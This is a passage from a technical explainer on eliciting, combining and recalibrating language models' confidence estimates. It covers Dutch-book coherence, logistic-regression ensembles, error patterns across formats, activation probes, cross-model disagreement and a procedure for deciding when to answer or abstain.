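Averaging repeated estimates from one format helps only if the estimates vary. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall within each of 14 related ranges, for 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The model answered each question in a separate session, to four decimal places. When they repeated the questions, 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, so averaging the passes made the forecasts only slightly more coherent.

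A prompt can produce varied estimates by asking for several in one reply, but they aren't independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-6.1 Sol. When asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club, the model answered 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, which surround its original answer and have a weighted mean of 1.925%.

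Jhang then tested whether asking for weights helps, using four models and problems whose correct probabilities can be calculated from the numbers in the prompt. One set required updating a base rate on new evidence. The other required averaging the success rates of two groups, with the same facts worded either as success rates or as failure rates. The table gives the average errors in percentage points, and the last column gives the average difference between answers to the two wordings.

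| Prompt | Updating error | Averaging error | Gap between wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One direct estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One estimate after working through the arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three errors by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points compared with asking for several estimates without weights. The weighting itself had almost no effect, since no error changed by more than 0.07 points when Jhang replaced the weighted mean with a plain mean of the same estimates. The errors therefore rose because asking for weights changed the estimates the model wrote.

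Weighted estimates increased the updating error by 5.46 points compared with one direct estimate, but reduced the averaging error by 5.76 points. They also reduced the gap between wordings by 5.18 points, though the interval adjusted for multiple comparisons included zero. Working through the arithmetic was best on all three measures. Calculation helps on these problems, so the results may not apply to questions such as the opening year of a canal, where there is nothing to calculate.

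### Measuring incoherence with a Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar use it to measure incoherence without knowing any outcomes. They treat each stated probability pᵢ as the price of a bet that pays 1 if event i happens. A bettor can buy the bet or sell it, and bᵢ is the stake, negative for a sale. The measure is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1 in absolute size:

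maximum over stakes of [minimum over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where yᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't.

In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a bet on each part and sell a third of a bet on the combined range. The payouts always cancel, which leaves a profit of 0.0333 / 3 = 0.0111.

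Making the probabilities coherent requires changing at least one of them by at least 0.0111, the same amount as this profit. Raising the probability of each of the two parts by 0.0111 and lowering that of the combined range by 0.0111 is enough to make the parts sum to the combined range.

Andrews and Sarkar don't compare elicitation formats, but the same calculation works for the three Suez numbers if all of them estimate the chance that "1869" is right. The three prices of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.70 are then for the same bet. A bettor can buy half a bet at 0.65 and sell half a bet at 0.95:

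| | "1869" is right | "1869" is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy half at 0.65 | +0.175 | −0.325 |
| Sell half at 0.95 | −0.025 | +0.475 |
| Total | +0.150 | +0.150 |

The sure profit is 0.15 per unit staked.

The three formats are coherent only if they give the same probability, but here they give 0.65, 0.70 and 0.95. If we measure distance by the largest deviation, the nearest single probability is 0.80, the midpoint of the extremes. It is 0.15 from each, which equals the profit. If we measure distance by the sum of squared deviations, the nearest is the mean, 0.77. The 0.70 lowers the mean but doesn't affect the midpoint.

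The mean is the safer choice if the goal is a good Brier score. Whether the answer is right or wrong, it scores 0.017 better than the three original numbers do on average. Using 0.80 doesn't guarantee an improvement, because if the answer is wrong it scores 0.640, worse than the original numbers' average score of 0.605.

Coherence doesn't ensure accuracy, because it concerns only how the probabilities relate to one another. If every format gave "1869" a probability of 0.05, no bettor could be sure of a profit, but the estimate would be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

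Making probabilities coherent can move one of them further from the truth. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has the model generate rival answers and normalizes its stated confidence over them. Suppose the model states 0.95 for 1869, 0.60 for 1859 and 0.35 for 1849. These sum to 1.90, although at most one of the years can be right. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities coherent but lowers 1869 to 0.50, which is less accurate if 1869 is the right answer. Over many questions, the same step may help an overconfident model.

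The more coherent models tended to be more accurate among the 15 that Andrews and Sarkar tested, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the sure profit and the Brier score. But the models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The average sure profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

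## Fitting the weights to graded answers

With a few hundred graded answers, a user can fit the weights instead of guessing them. The usual method is logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict whether an answer is right and also recalibrates the combined estimate. Because it does both at once, a user can easily credit the combination with an improvement that recalibration alone would have produced.

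### Recalibrating a single format

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to the graded answers:

log odds of being right = a + b × (log odds of the score).

In the invented example with ten answers, 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.9 were right, as were 40% of those given 0.6. Platt scaling can fit this exactly with b = 1 and a = −0.81, which lowers every answer's log odds by 0.81. Temperature scaling, applied to a single yes-or-no probability, keeps a at 0 and fits only b. It can move probabilities toward or away from 0.5 but not across it, so it cannot turn 0.6 into 0.4.

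Isotonic regression sorts the graded answers by score and finds the best-fitting function that never decreases, without assuming a straight line. Wherever a higher score goes with lower accuracy, it merges the neighboring groups. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 to ten answers each, and 5, 8 and 7 of them are right. The 0.95 group is less accurate than the 0.90 group, so the method merges them and both scores become 15/20, or 0.75. The 0.80 becomes 0.50. Isotonic regression can follow any increasing curve, but merging creates ties, whereas Platt scaling with a positive b leaves the ranking unchanged.

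On math problems, Ma and colleagues found that both kinds of recalibration greatly reduced ECE when the graded answers came from the same dataset as the new ones. Isotonic regression often needed only 50 graded answers, although the number depended on how hard the dataset was. With so few answers, however, the fitted function may have only one or two steps.

### The procedure for several formats

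1. Split the graded answers by question, fit the weights on one part and keep the other for testing. With only a few hundred answers, five-fold cross-validation wastes less data. It fits on four fifths of the answers, scores the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every answer has a score from a fit that didn't include it.

2. Clip each probability, for example to between 0.01 and 0.99, and convert it to log odds. Log strengths from pairwise comparison can go in as they are, provided the model has compared the new answers with the graded ones.

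3. Fit the intercept b₀ and one weight per format in

   ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

   where each x is a format's log odds and p is the combined probability. The fit minimizes the average log loss, which is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, plus a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²). The penalty is called regularization, and it keeps the weights from growing large to match accidents in the data. One should first put the inputs on a common scale, so that the penalty treats them equally, and choose λ by cross-validation within the fitting part.

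4. On the test answers, compare the result with the best single format, chosen and recalibrated on the fitting part, as for a plain average.

For the Suez answer, suppose the fit gives weights of 0.3 for the stated confidence, 0.5 for the token probability and 0.6 for the sampling frequency, with an intercept of −0.6. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Probability | Log odds | Weight | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
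| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Sampling frequency | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Intercept | | | | −0.60 |
| Total | | | | 1.10 |

Log odds of 1.10 correspond to a probability of 0.75. The linear average of the same three numbers was 0.77, and the log-odds average was 0.81.

Logistic regression includes those log-odds rules as special cases. With three weights of 1/3 and an intercept of 0, it gives the plain log-odds average. The weights here sum to 1.4, so the regression is equivalent to taking a weighted log-odds average and extremizing it by a factor of 1.4 away from a base rate of 0.82. The weighted average is 0.77, which is below the base rate, so extremizing lowers it to 0.75. The regression estimates both the factor and the base rate, which a user without graded answers has to guess.

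### Tests on four models and nine datasets

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) found that the ranking of individual scores varied a lot between datasets, which is a reason to fit weights for each use. Their ensemble, a weighted average of these scores with weights tuned on graded answers, usually beat each score alone.

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard extended this work in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on nine datasets covering math, factual questions, reading comprehension, code, and long answers split into separate claims. For short answers, the inputs included token scores, P(True), stated confidence and several measures of agreement with ten samples. They combined these scores using logistic regression, a weighted average, random forest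 and gradient boosting, the last two of which build many decision trees. For each dataset, they repeated the fit on 25 random splits, using 70% of the answers for fitting and 30% for testing.

The ensembles had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings. The gains were often small, such as from 0.86 to 0.88 for GPT-4o on code, but reached 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of math problems. Chauhan and colleagues note that they chose the best single score using the test answers, which gives it an advantage no user would have. But the count of 30 also uses whichever of the four ensembles did best. Based on the rounded figures in their tables, logistic regression alone beat the best single score in 25 settings, tied in 5 and lost in 2, so the gain in ranking doesn't depend on choosing the best ensemble afterwards. Fixed rules such as CoCoA, which was one of the inputs,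 never had the highest AUROC.

The 29 wins on ECE are harder to interpret. The best ensemble's ECE never exceeded 0.06, but the ensembles were fitted to the grades, while the single scores were not recalibrated. The four settings below help separate the effect of combining scores from the effect of fitting to the grades, because the weighted average and the logistic regression combine the same scores and rank the answers equally well.

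| Setting | AUROC, both methods | ECE, weighted average | ECE, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SimpleQA | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini, SimpleQA | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, BigMath | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The weighted average also uses the grades, but only to maximize AUROC, and its weights must sum to 1, so it can't correct scores that are all too high. Combining the scores left ECE as high as 0.42, and fitting the output to the observed rate of right answers lowered it. Platt scaling would do the same for a single score, so the 29 wins on ECE are weak evidence for combining formats. The 30 wins on AUROC are much better evidence because Platt scaling couldn't produce them.

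### A comparison with recalibrated scores

In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did recalibrate the single scores. They had gpt-oss-20b judge whether students' short answers to science questions were correct. They wanted the probability that the student's answer was right, so when the model judged an answer wrong, they subtracted its confidence from 1. A confidence of 0.9 in "incorrect" became a 0.1 probability that the student was right.

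They fitted a random forest on 10% of the 4,562 student answers and tested it on the rest. The inputs were a stated confidence, the token probability of the label, the agreement among samples and the length of the student's answer. A second version added a feature based on the students' answers rather than on the model. It grouped similar answers and measured how mixed the human grades were within each group. Cong and colleagues applied Platt scaling to every score, single or combined:

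| Score | Brier | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 |
| Sampling frequency | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| Three formats and answer length | 0.172 | 0.066 |
| The same, plus mixed grades | 0.138 | 0.044 |

When the single formats and the combinations were all recalibrated, the best single format had a lower ECE than either combination. The combinations still had better Brier scores, because their better separation of right answers from wrong ones outweighed their worse calibration. Assigning every answer a probability of 42%, the overall rate of correct answers, would give a Brier score of 0.244.

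Combining the three formats with answer length improved the Brier score by 0.014 over sampling alone. Adding the mixed-grades feature improved it by another 0.034, so most of the gain in this test came from information that none of the formats contained. The small gain from the formats is uncertain because the test covers only one model and one dataset and has no confidence intervals.

### Monotone fusion

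An ordinary regression can give a format a negative weight, so that higher confidence in that format lowers the combined probability. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rule this out by requiring every weight to be positive. Their method, monotone confidence fusion, combines token probability and stated confidence for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images.

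The method has five inputs. The first two are the log odds of the token probability p and of the stated confidence s. The third is the log odds of an agreement score, exp(−(p − s)²/τ). This score is 1 when p and s are equal and falls as they move apart, at a rate set by τ. The fourth is the gap between the two highest option probabilities, and the fifth is the negative entropy of the option probabilities. To keep a weight positive, the method fits an unrestricted number v and uses ln(1 + eᵛ) as the weight. With only the token probability as input, the formula would be the same as Platt scaling.

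The agreement score is 1 whether both formats give 0.95 or both give 0.20. Its weight must be positive, so agreement raises the combined probability in both cases, even though two low estimates that agree give little reason for more confidence. The default clipping limit of 0.999999 is also extreme. It gives a stated confidence of 1 log odds of 13.8, almost five times those of 0.95.

The fused score had a lower ECE than the better of the two raw scores in 28 of 30 combinations of five open-weight models and six benchmarks. AUROC, which measures ranking, improved less reliably. Excluding MMMU-Pro, the benchmark with expert-level questions, it rose in 13 of the 25 remaining combinations, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 2.

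The results for InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.514 | 0.503 |
| Stated confidence | 0.419 | 0.704 |
| Fused score | 0.024 | 0.605 |

The token probability was no better than chance at ranking these answers, and adding it to the stated confidence lowered AUROC by a tenth of a point. Platt scaling of the stated confidence alone would have kept AUROC at 0.704 and probably removed most of the calibration error. Dang and colleagues describe their method as mainly a way to recalibrate, which fits these results, but they didn't compare it with a recalibrated single score.

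A regression fitted to enough answers like those in the test set should give a useless score a weight near zero, so a loss this large suggests that the answers used for fitting were too few or too different from the test answers.

### How much stated confidence adds

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser et al., 2026) tested whether stated confidence adds information to scores based on a model's written reasoning. The study used Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B on three sets of difficult questions. A second model proposed answers to each question without seeing the reasoning. The three models, three question sets and two versions of this second model gave 18 settings of about 200 questions each.

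The reasoning score, called geometry, uses an embedding model. Such a model turns text into vectors so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The score measures how close the reasoning comes to each proposed answer just before it ends, and adds a measure of how strongly five samples agree. For the stated confidence, the language model was shown its own reasoning and gave a number from 0 to 100. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues fitted one logistic regression for each type of score and another to combine the results, using five-fold cross-validation throughout.

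Adding stated confidence to the reasoning score changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 in the median setting, but the effect varied widely:

| Setting | Reasoning score | Stated confidence | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, medical questions | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gemini, graduate-level science | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Llama, mixed subjects | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The largest gain over the reasoning score was 0.15, in the first row, but stated confidence alone did just as well there. The combination beat both parts in 8 of the 18 settings, tied with the better one in 4 and did worse than it in 6. With so few questions, many of these differences could be due to chance. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues recommend using stated confidence only after checking that it helps in the setting at hand.

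The headline result needs more caution because it relies on the answer key. With a third score, called coverage, the combination beat the agreement among eight samples in all six settings that compared the two, by a median of 0.075 AUROC. Coverage depends on whether the second model's proposals include the correct answer, which a judge model checks against the answer key. Users can't compute coverage for a question whose answer is unknown, so they couldn't get this gain in practice.

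### Few graded answers and near-duplicate scores

Chauhan and colleagues report gains from as few as 100 graded answers. Logistic regression typically stopped improving after 200 or 300, while the tree methods needed 300 to 500, so logistic regression makes sense when there is little data. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also found that a more flexible model in the second stage lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.023.

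For fitting weights, the number of answers in the rarer class, right or wrong, matters more than the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% of one set of factual questions right, so 100 graded answers would include only about six mistakes, far too few to fit several weights. For GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA, right answers were the rarer class, at only 8%.

The test is also imprecise when few of the answers are wrong. An AUROC of 0.80, measured on 80 right and 20 wrong answers, has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing two scores on the same answers is usually more precise, but detecting a gain of 0.02 still takes many more than 100 answers.

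Near-duplicate scores make the individual weights unstable. If the token probability and the sampling frequency were almost equal for every graded answer, the data would determine only the sum of their weights. The weights 0.5 and 0.6 would fit about as well as 2.1 and −1.0, since both pairs sum to 1.1. But for a new answer with a token probability of 0.95, a sampling frequency of 0.70, and a stated confidence of 0.95, the first pair gives 0.91 and the second gives 0.996, with the same intercept as before. Regularization favors the first pair because its squared weights have a smaller sum. Requiring positive weights would rule out the second.

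A fitted weight doesn't measure how useful a format is. If sampling gets a weight of 0.6 and stated confidence gets 0.3, the lower weight may only mean that another input already provides most of the information in the stated confidence.

Duplicates also add little information. When Chauhan and colleagues restricted the ensemble to six token scores from a single reply, it beat the best of the six in only 11 of 20 settings. The scores were often nearly interchangeable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, all six had an AUROC of 0.60 or 0.61. Ensembles that used only the text of replies, combining stated confidence with several measures of agreement, beat their best input in 19 of 20 settings.

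More inputs can make the result worse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the text-only ensemble had an AUROC of 0.857, while the ensemble with every score had 0.822. The model got 93% of these questions right, so the 700 answers used for fitting included only about 50 mistakes.

### When the questions or the model change

The fitted ranking seems to hold when the questions change moderately. Chauhan and colleagues fitted ensembles on one dataset and tested them on another from the same field, such as a second set of math problems. The ensembles beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in 2 and lost in 3. The largest loss from switching datasets was 0.03 AUROC. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues saw a similar drop for their reasoning score, from a median of 0.696 within a setting to 0.659 across benchmarks.

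Neither result shows that the probabilities remain calibrated, since AUROC does not change when every probability shifts by the same amount. GPT-4o mini answered 89% of HotpotQA questions correctly but only 8% of SimpleQA questions, although both datasets consist of factual questions. An intercept fitted on HotpotQA would probably be far too high for SimpleQA.

If the model's accuracy changes but right answers still get the same spread of scores as before, and so do wrong ones, the fit can be corrected by adding a constant to the intercept. That constant is the log odds of the new accuracy minus the log odds of the old. Suppose the fit for the Suez answer used questions on which the model was right 80% of the time, and the model is right on only 50% of the new ones. The intercept then changes by 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, which lowers the total from 1.10 to −0.29 and the probability from 0.75 to 0.43.

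Dang and colleagues include a similar correction, which moves the intercept until the mean probability equals the accuracy on a separate set of graded answers. This leaves the ranking unchanged and estimates only one number, so a small sample from the new questions can be enough. With 100 answers, the accuracy has a standard error of at most 0.05. If the data haven't changed, the correction does almost nothing, because logistic regression with an unpenalized intercept already makes the mean probability equal the accuracy on the answers used for fitting.

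A new intercept can't correct for a change in what the scores mean. A different prompt can turn token scores from too low to too high, as Kim and Kang found, and a model update could change how often the model states 95%. Ma and colleagues found that a recalibration function often transferred between datasets or models, but not equally well in both directions. One possible reason is that a function fitted to scores that all lie near 1 has little basis for handling lower scores.

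Chauhan and colleagues didn't test transfer between fields or between models, so a user who changes the model, prompt or temperature should grade a new sample and check both the Brier score and the AUROC. If only the calibration has worsened, a new intercept or Platt scaling of the combined score may be enough. If the AUROC has fallen too, the weights need refitting.

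## Using disagreement between formats to find errors

Averaging the estimates from two formats hides how far apart they were. That gap can help a user decide what to do next, because some errors show up in token probabilities and others in repeated samples. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts answers into four patterns (Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted) by whether token confidence and agreement among samples are high or low.

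### The four patterns

The errors and numbers in this table are invented.

| Pattern | Token confidence | Agreement | Average | Example error | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 | After reasoning, the model gives one of several figures for the canal's first-year revenue, each with near certainty | Sampling |
| Knotted | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.65 | The model keeps naming the same wrong engineer but gives the name a low P(True) | Token probability |
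| Confabulation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | The model names one of several captains for the first ship, each with low probability | Either format |
| Entrenched | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | The model always answers 1859 because it has learned the wrong opening date | Neither format |

The average is 0.65 for both Drift and Knotted, the same as for an answer that scored 0.65 in both formats. It doesn't show that another run would probably give a different answer with Drift, or that the model doubts an answer that hardly ever changes with Knotted. With Confabulation, the average is still low, so averaging loses little information. With Entrenched, the formats agree, and the average makes a wrong answer look well supported.

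The two mixed patterns can occur when probability is split across different wordings of the same answer, or when the model reasons before answering. They can also occur when the token score is P(True), as in 7 of Chauhan's 12 settings, because P(True) is elicited with a different question.

### How often the patterns contain errors

Chauhan tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HaluEval (questions meant to provoke made-up answers), PopQA (questions about well-known and obscure subjects) and SelfAware (questions with no known answer). Each model answered each question five times at a temperature of 1. For each model and dataset, Chauhan used the token score and the agreement score with the highest AUROC.

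Chauhan used graded answers to set the threshold between high and low, choosing the value that maximized Youden's J, which is the share of wrong answers below the threshold minus the share of right answers below it. For Llama on TriviaQA, the threshold was 0.996, so even a P(True) of 0.99 counted as low. When Chauhan set the thresholds by five-fold cross-validation instead, the most common pattern stayed the same in 11 of 12 groups of questions, but a pattern's share moved by up to 12 percentage points.

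Answers with middling scores are especially likely to change groups when the threshold changes. The Suez answer has scores of 0.65 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.60 for both scores, it falls in the high-high group. With 0.68 it is classified as Knotted, and with 0.80 as Confabulation, even though it is correct.

The token and agreement scores disagreed on 21% to 42% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and dataset. All of these disagreements fall under Drift or Knotted by definition, so this doesn't confirm anything about the patterns.

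To find out whether disagreement points to errors, one also has to count the right answers in each group. Chauhan gives enough figures to do this for Llama on TriviaQA:

| Token confidence | Agreement | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 237 | 35 | 15% |
| High | Low | 52 | 23 | 44% |
| Low | High | 63 | 28 | 44% |
| Low | Low | 148 | 119 | 80% |

Llama got 41% of all the questions wrong, so an answer on which the two scores disagreed was hardly more likely to be wrong than any other. Answers with two low scores were much more likely to be wrong. Averaging the scores would also put these groups in the right order, so here the patterns of agreement and disagreement are more useful for choosing the next step than for ranking answers.

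### Tests that didn't use the defining scores

For one independent test, Chauhan used language models as judges to rate each answer. Agreement among samples should miss Entrenched and Knotted errors, and a judge might catch them. The results for Llama on PopQA fit this expectation: 72% of the wrong answers on which the judge and the agreement score disagreed had one of those two patterns. But for GPT-4o on the same dataset, 70% of these answers were Confabulation errors. In that pattern, a disagreement means the judge accepted a wrong answer that the agreement score had flagged. Chauhan counts this result as support for the patterns, but they imply that a judge should catch these errors too.

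Another test used labels that came with the questions. As predicted, Confabulation was the most common pattern for obscure PopQA subjects, accounting for 38% to 50% of answers, and most answers about well-known subjects were in the high-high group. However, the test included correct answers, which usually also have two high scores, so it provides little evidence about errors.

### Fabricated answers to unanswerable questions

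On SelfAware, the models should have admitted they didn't know, but Chauhan graded 88% to 93% of their replies as confident fabrications. Every kind of score fell to about chance or below. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and P(True), which had reached 0.68 on TriviaQA, fell to 0.33. The models' ratings of their own answers, the study's closest equivalent to verbalized confidence, had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.50. Combining scores didn't help, with AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61.

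If a model repeats a fabrication in every sample, gives it a high token probability and rates it as correct, no formula that combines only those estimates can separate it from a right answer with the same estimates.

Chauhan's figures are weaker evidence than they seem. All the questions were unanswerable, so AUROC measured whether the scores ranked admissions of ignorance above fabrications, not whether they could tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, which is what a user needs. The grading program looked for stock phrases such as "I don't know" and would have marked some honest replies as fabrications. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the agreement score used exact matching, which gave 0 for every reply. The threshold then put all of them on the high-agreement side, so their placement as Entrenched is partly an artifact.

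### What probes of internal activations recover

Because probes are trained on a model's internal activations, they can use information that doesn't reach the output. Chauhan trained probes on Llama's right and wrong TriviaQA answers and tested them on SelfAware. A probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.74 on new TriviaQA answers but only 0.43 on SelfAware. Probes on layers 8 and 24 reached 0.63 and 0.61 on SelfAware, but only the layer 8 result was still distinguishable from chance after a correction for testing four layers. The signal is weak and rests on just 36 honest replies.

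Training a probe to recognize unanswerable questions directly may work better. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports a direction in activation space that detects them across several datasets. Pushing a model's activations along that direction also made it abstain. But such a probe may only detect how the questions are phrased. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes that in some datasets about known unknowns, wording alone separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's samples would disagree. In 9 of 11 settings with factual questions, a classifier that used only the question's words did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe was useful.

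Probes are more useful for ordinary questions that a model keeps getting wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that models repeated in all 15 samples. They compared how well several scores detected these errors with how well they detected errors that varied between samples. The table gives AUROC averaged over four models and two datasets, with each probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

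| Score | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, plus a probe of a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Agreement was bound to fail on the repeated errors because Tan and colleagues selected them for full agreement, but the probe kept much of its accuracy. The probe needs graded answers and access to the activations, which rules out most commercial models. It also doesn't always outperform the model's output. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a probe on Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the recalibrated token probability.

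A probe can also detect a mistake without predicting its consequences. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of one step with a wrong number. In every model, a probe distinguished these problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but it did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. Stated confidence didn't predict this either, because it collapsed to two extreme values with about the same error rate. The chance-level results are imprecise because a failure counted only if the model could solve the unaltered problem, and no model solved more than 31% of those.

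### What a second model adds

A second model helps when it doesn't share the first model's consistent errors. Tan and colleagues report that, on the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models. The score for the mixed set measures how much the first model's answers differ in meaning from the others'. Its average AUROC was higher on all ten tasks, by 0.15 on HotpotQA. Disagreement with other models separated right from wrong answers best when the first model's own samples agreed. A rule that consults a second model only when the first seems unsure would therefore miss many of the errors a second model is best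 at detecting. The method works less well for tasks such as summarization, where good answers can differ.

Having the second model read the first model's answer, instead of writing its own, takes less compute. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure the second model's surprise as the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the answer's tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token uncertainty. On TriviaQA, the first model's own scores were sometimes better.

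Models from different developers can still share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compares answers to 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14. Given how often each model picked each letter, they would have matched on about 5 by chance.

### When to average, sample, consult or abstain

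These results suggest the following procedure, which no study has tested as a whole.

1. **Check whether the question has an answer the model could know.** If it has a false premise, concerns events after the model's training or has no known answer, look it up or abstain. Chauhan recommends this step before any scoring, since the scores may not reveal a fabrication later.

2. **Rule out false disagreement.** Make sure every format scored the same answer, add up the probabilities of different wordings, and check how the samples were grouped. For multiple-choice questions, shuffle the options as well. When *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tried this with GPT-4.1, the content of the most common answer stayed the same for only 56% of the questions.

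3. **Average if the remaining gap is small.** A gap of less than about two standard errors of the sampling frequency may be noise. With graded answers, a fitted combination is better, and it can use the gap as an input, as Dang and colleagues' method does. If the gap is large and the model reasoned first, rely on the sampling frequency rather than the answer's token probability.

4. **Collect more samples only if they could change the decision.** They help when the sampling frequency is close to the threshold for acting. If it is clearly low, more samples only measure the same uncertainty more precisely. Stopping once a clear majority emerges saves calls. In a simulation in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, this used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

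5. **Consult an independent model if a mistake would be costly and the formats agree on a high probability.** This is where an Entrenched error would be. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. A second model is also worth consulting if the first keeps giving an answer to which it assigns a low P(True).

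6. **Abstain if the final probability is too low for the stakes.** If a wrong answer costs c times as much as a right one gains, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). The user should apply this rule rather than ask the model whether to abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that stated confidence predicts a model's decision to abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right, so that decision may add little new information.

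The Suez question passes the first step because the opening date is well documented. Once the other wordings are included, its token probability matches the sampling frequency of 0.70.

The stated confidence of 0.95 is still 2.5 standard errors above 0.70, which is too far to use a plain average. It is also the least trustworthy of the three numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when asked for a number, but in 14% when asked for words. The fitted weights from the earlier example account for this kind of overconfidence and give 0.75.

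If the harm from a wrong answer is twice the benefit of a right one, the threshold is 2/3, and the user can accept "1869" without further checks. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.90. More samples are unlikely to raise the estimate that far, so the user should consult another model.

How much the second model's answer matters depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose it would answer "1869" 80% of the time if that were right. The table shows how its answer would change the 0.75, for two assumptions about how often it would also say "1869" if that were wrong:

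| Chance of repeating the error | Second model says 1869 | Second model gives another year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.55 |

If the second model agrees and rarely shares the first one's errors, the user can accept the answer. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, the probability that the answer is correct stays below 0.90 even when the two agree, and the user should look up the date or abstain.

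## What disagreement shows about the model's beliefs

The gap between formats may also reveal something about the model itself. If a model states a probability of 0.95 for "1869" but gives that answer in only 70% of samples, either number could be closer to its credence, or it may have no credence at all. Philosophers usually treat a credence as a state that combines with an agent's desires to explain its actions. By that standard, a measure of a model's credence should predict the model's choices, even if the credence is badly wrong.

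### Three accounts and their predictions

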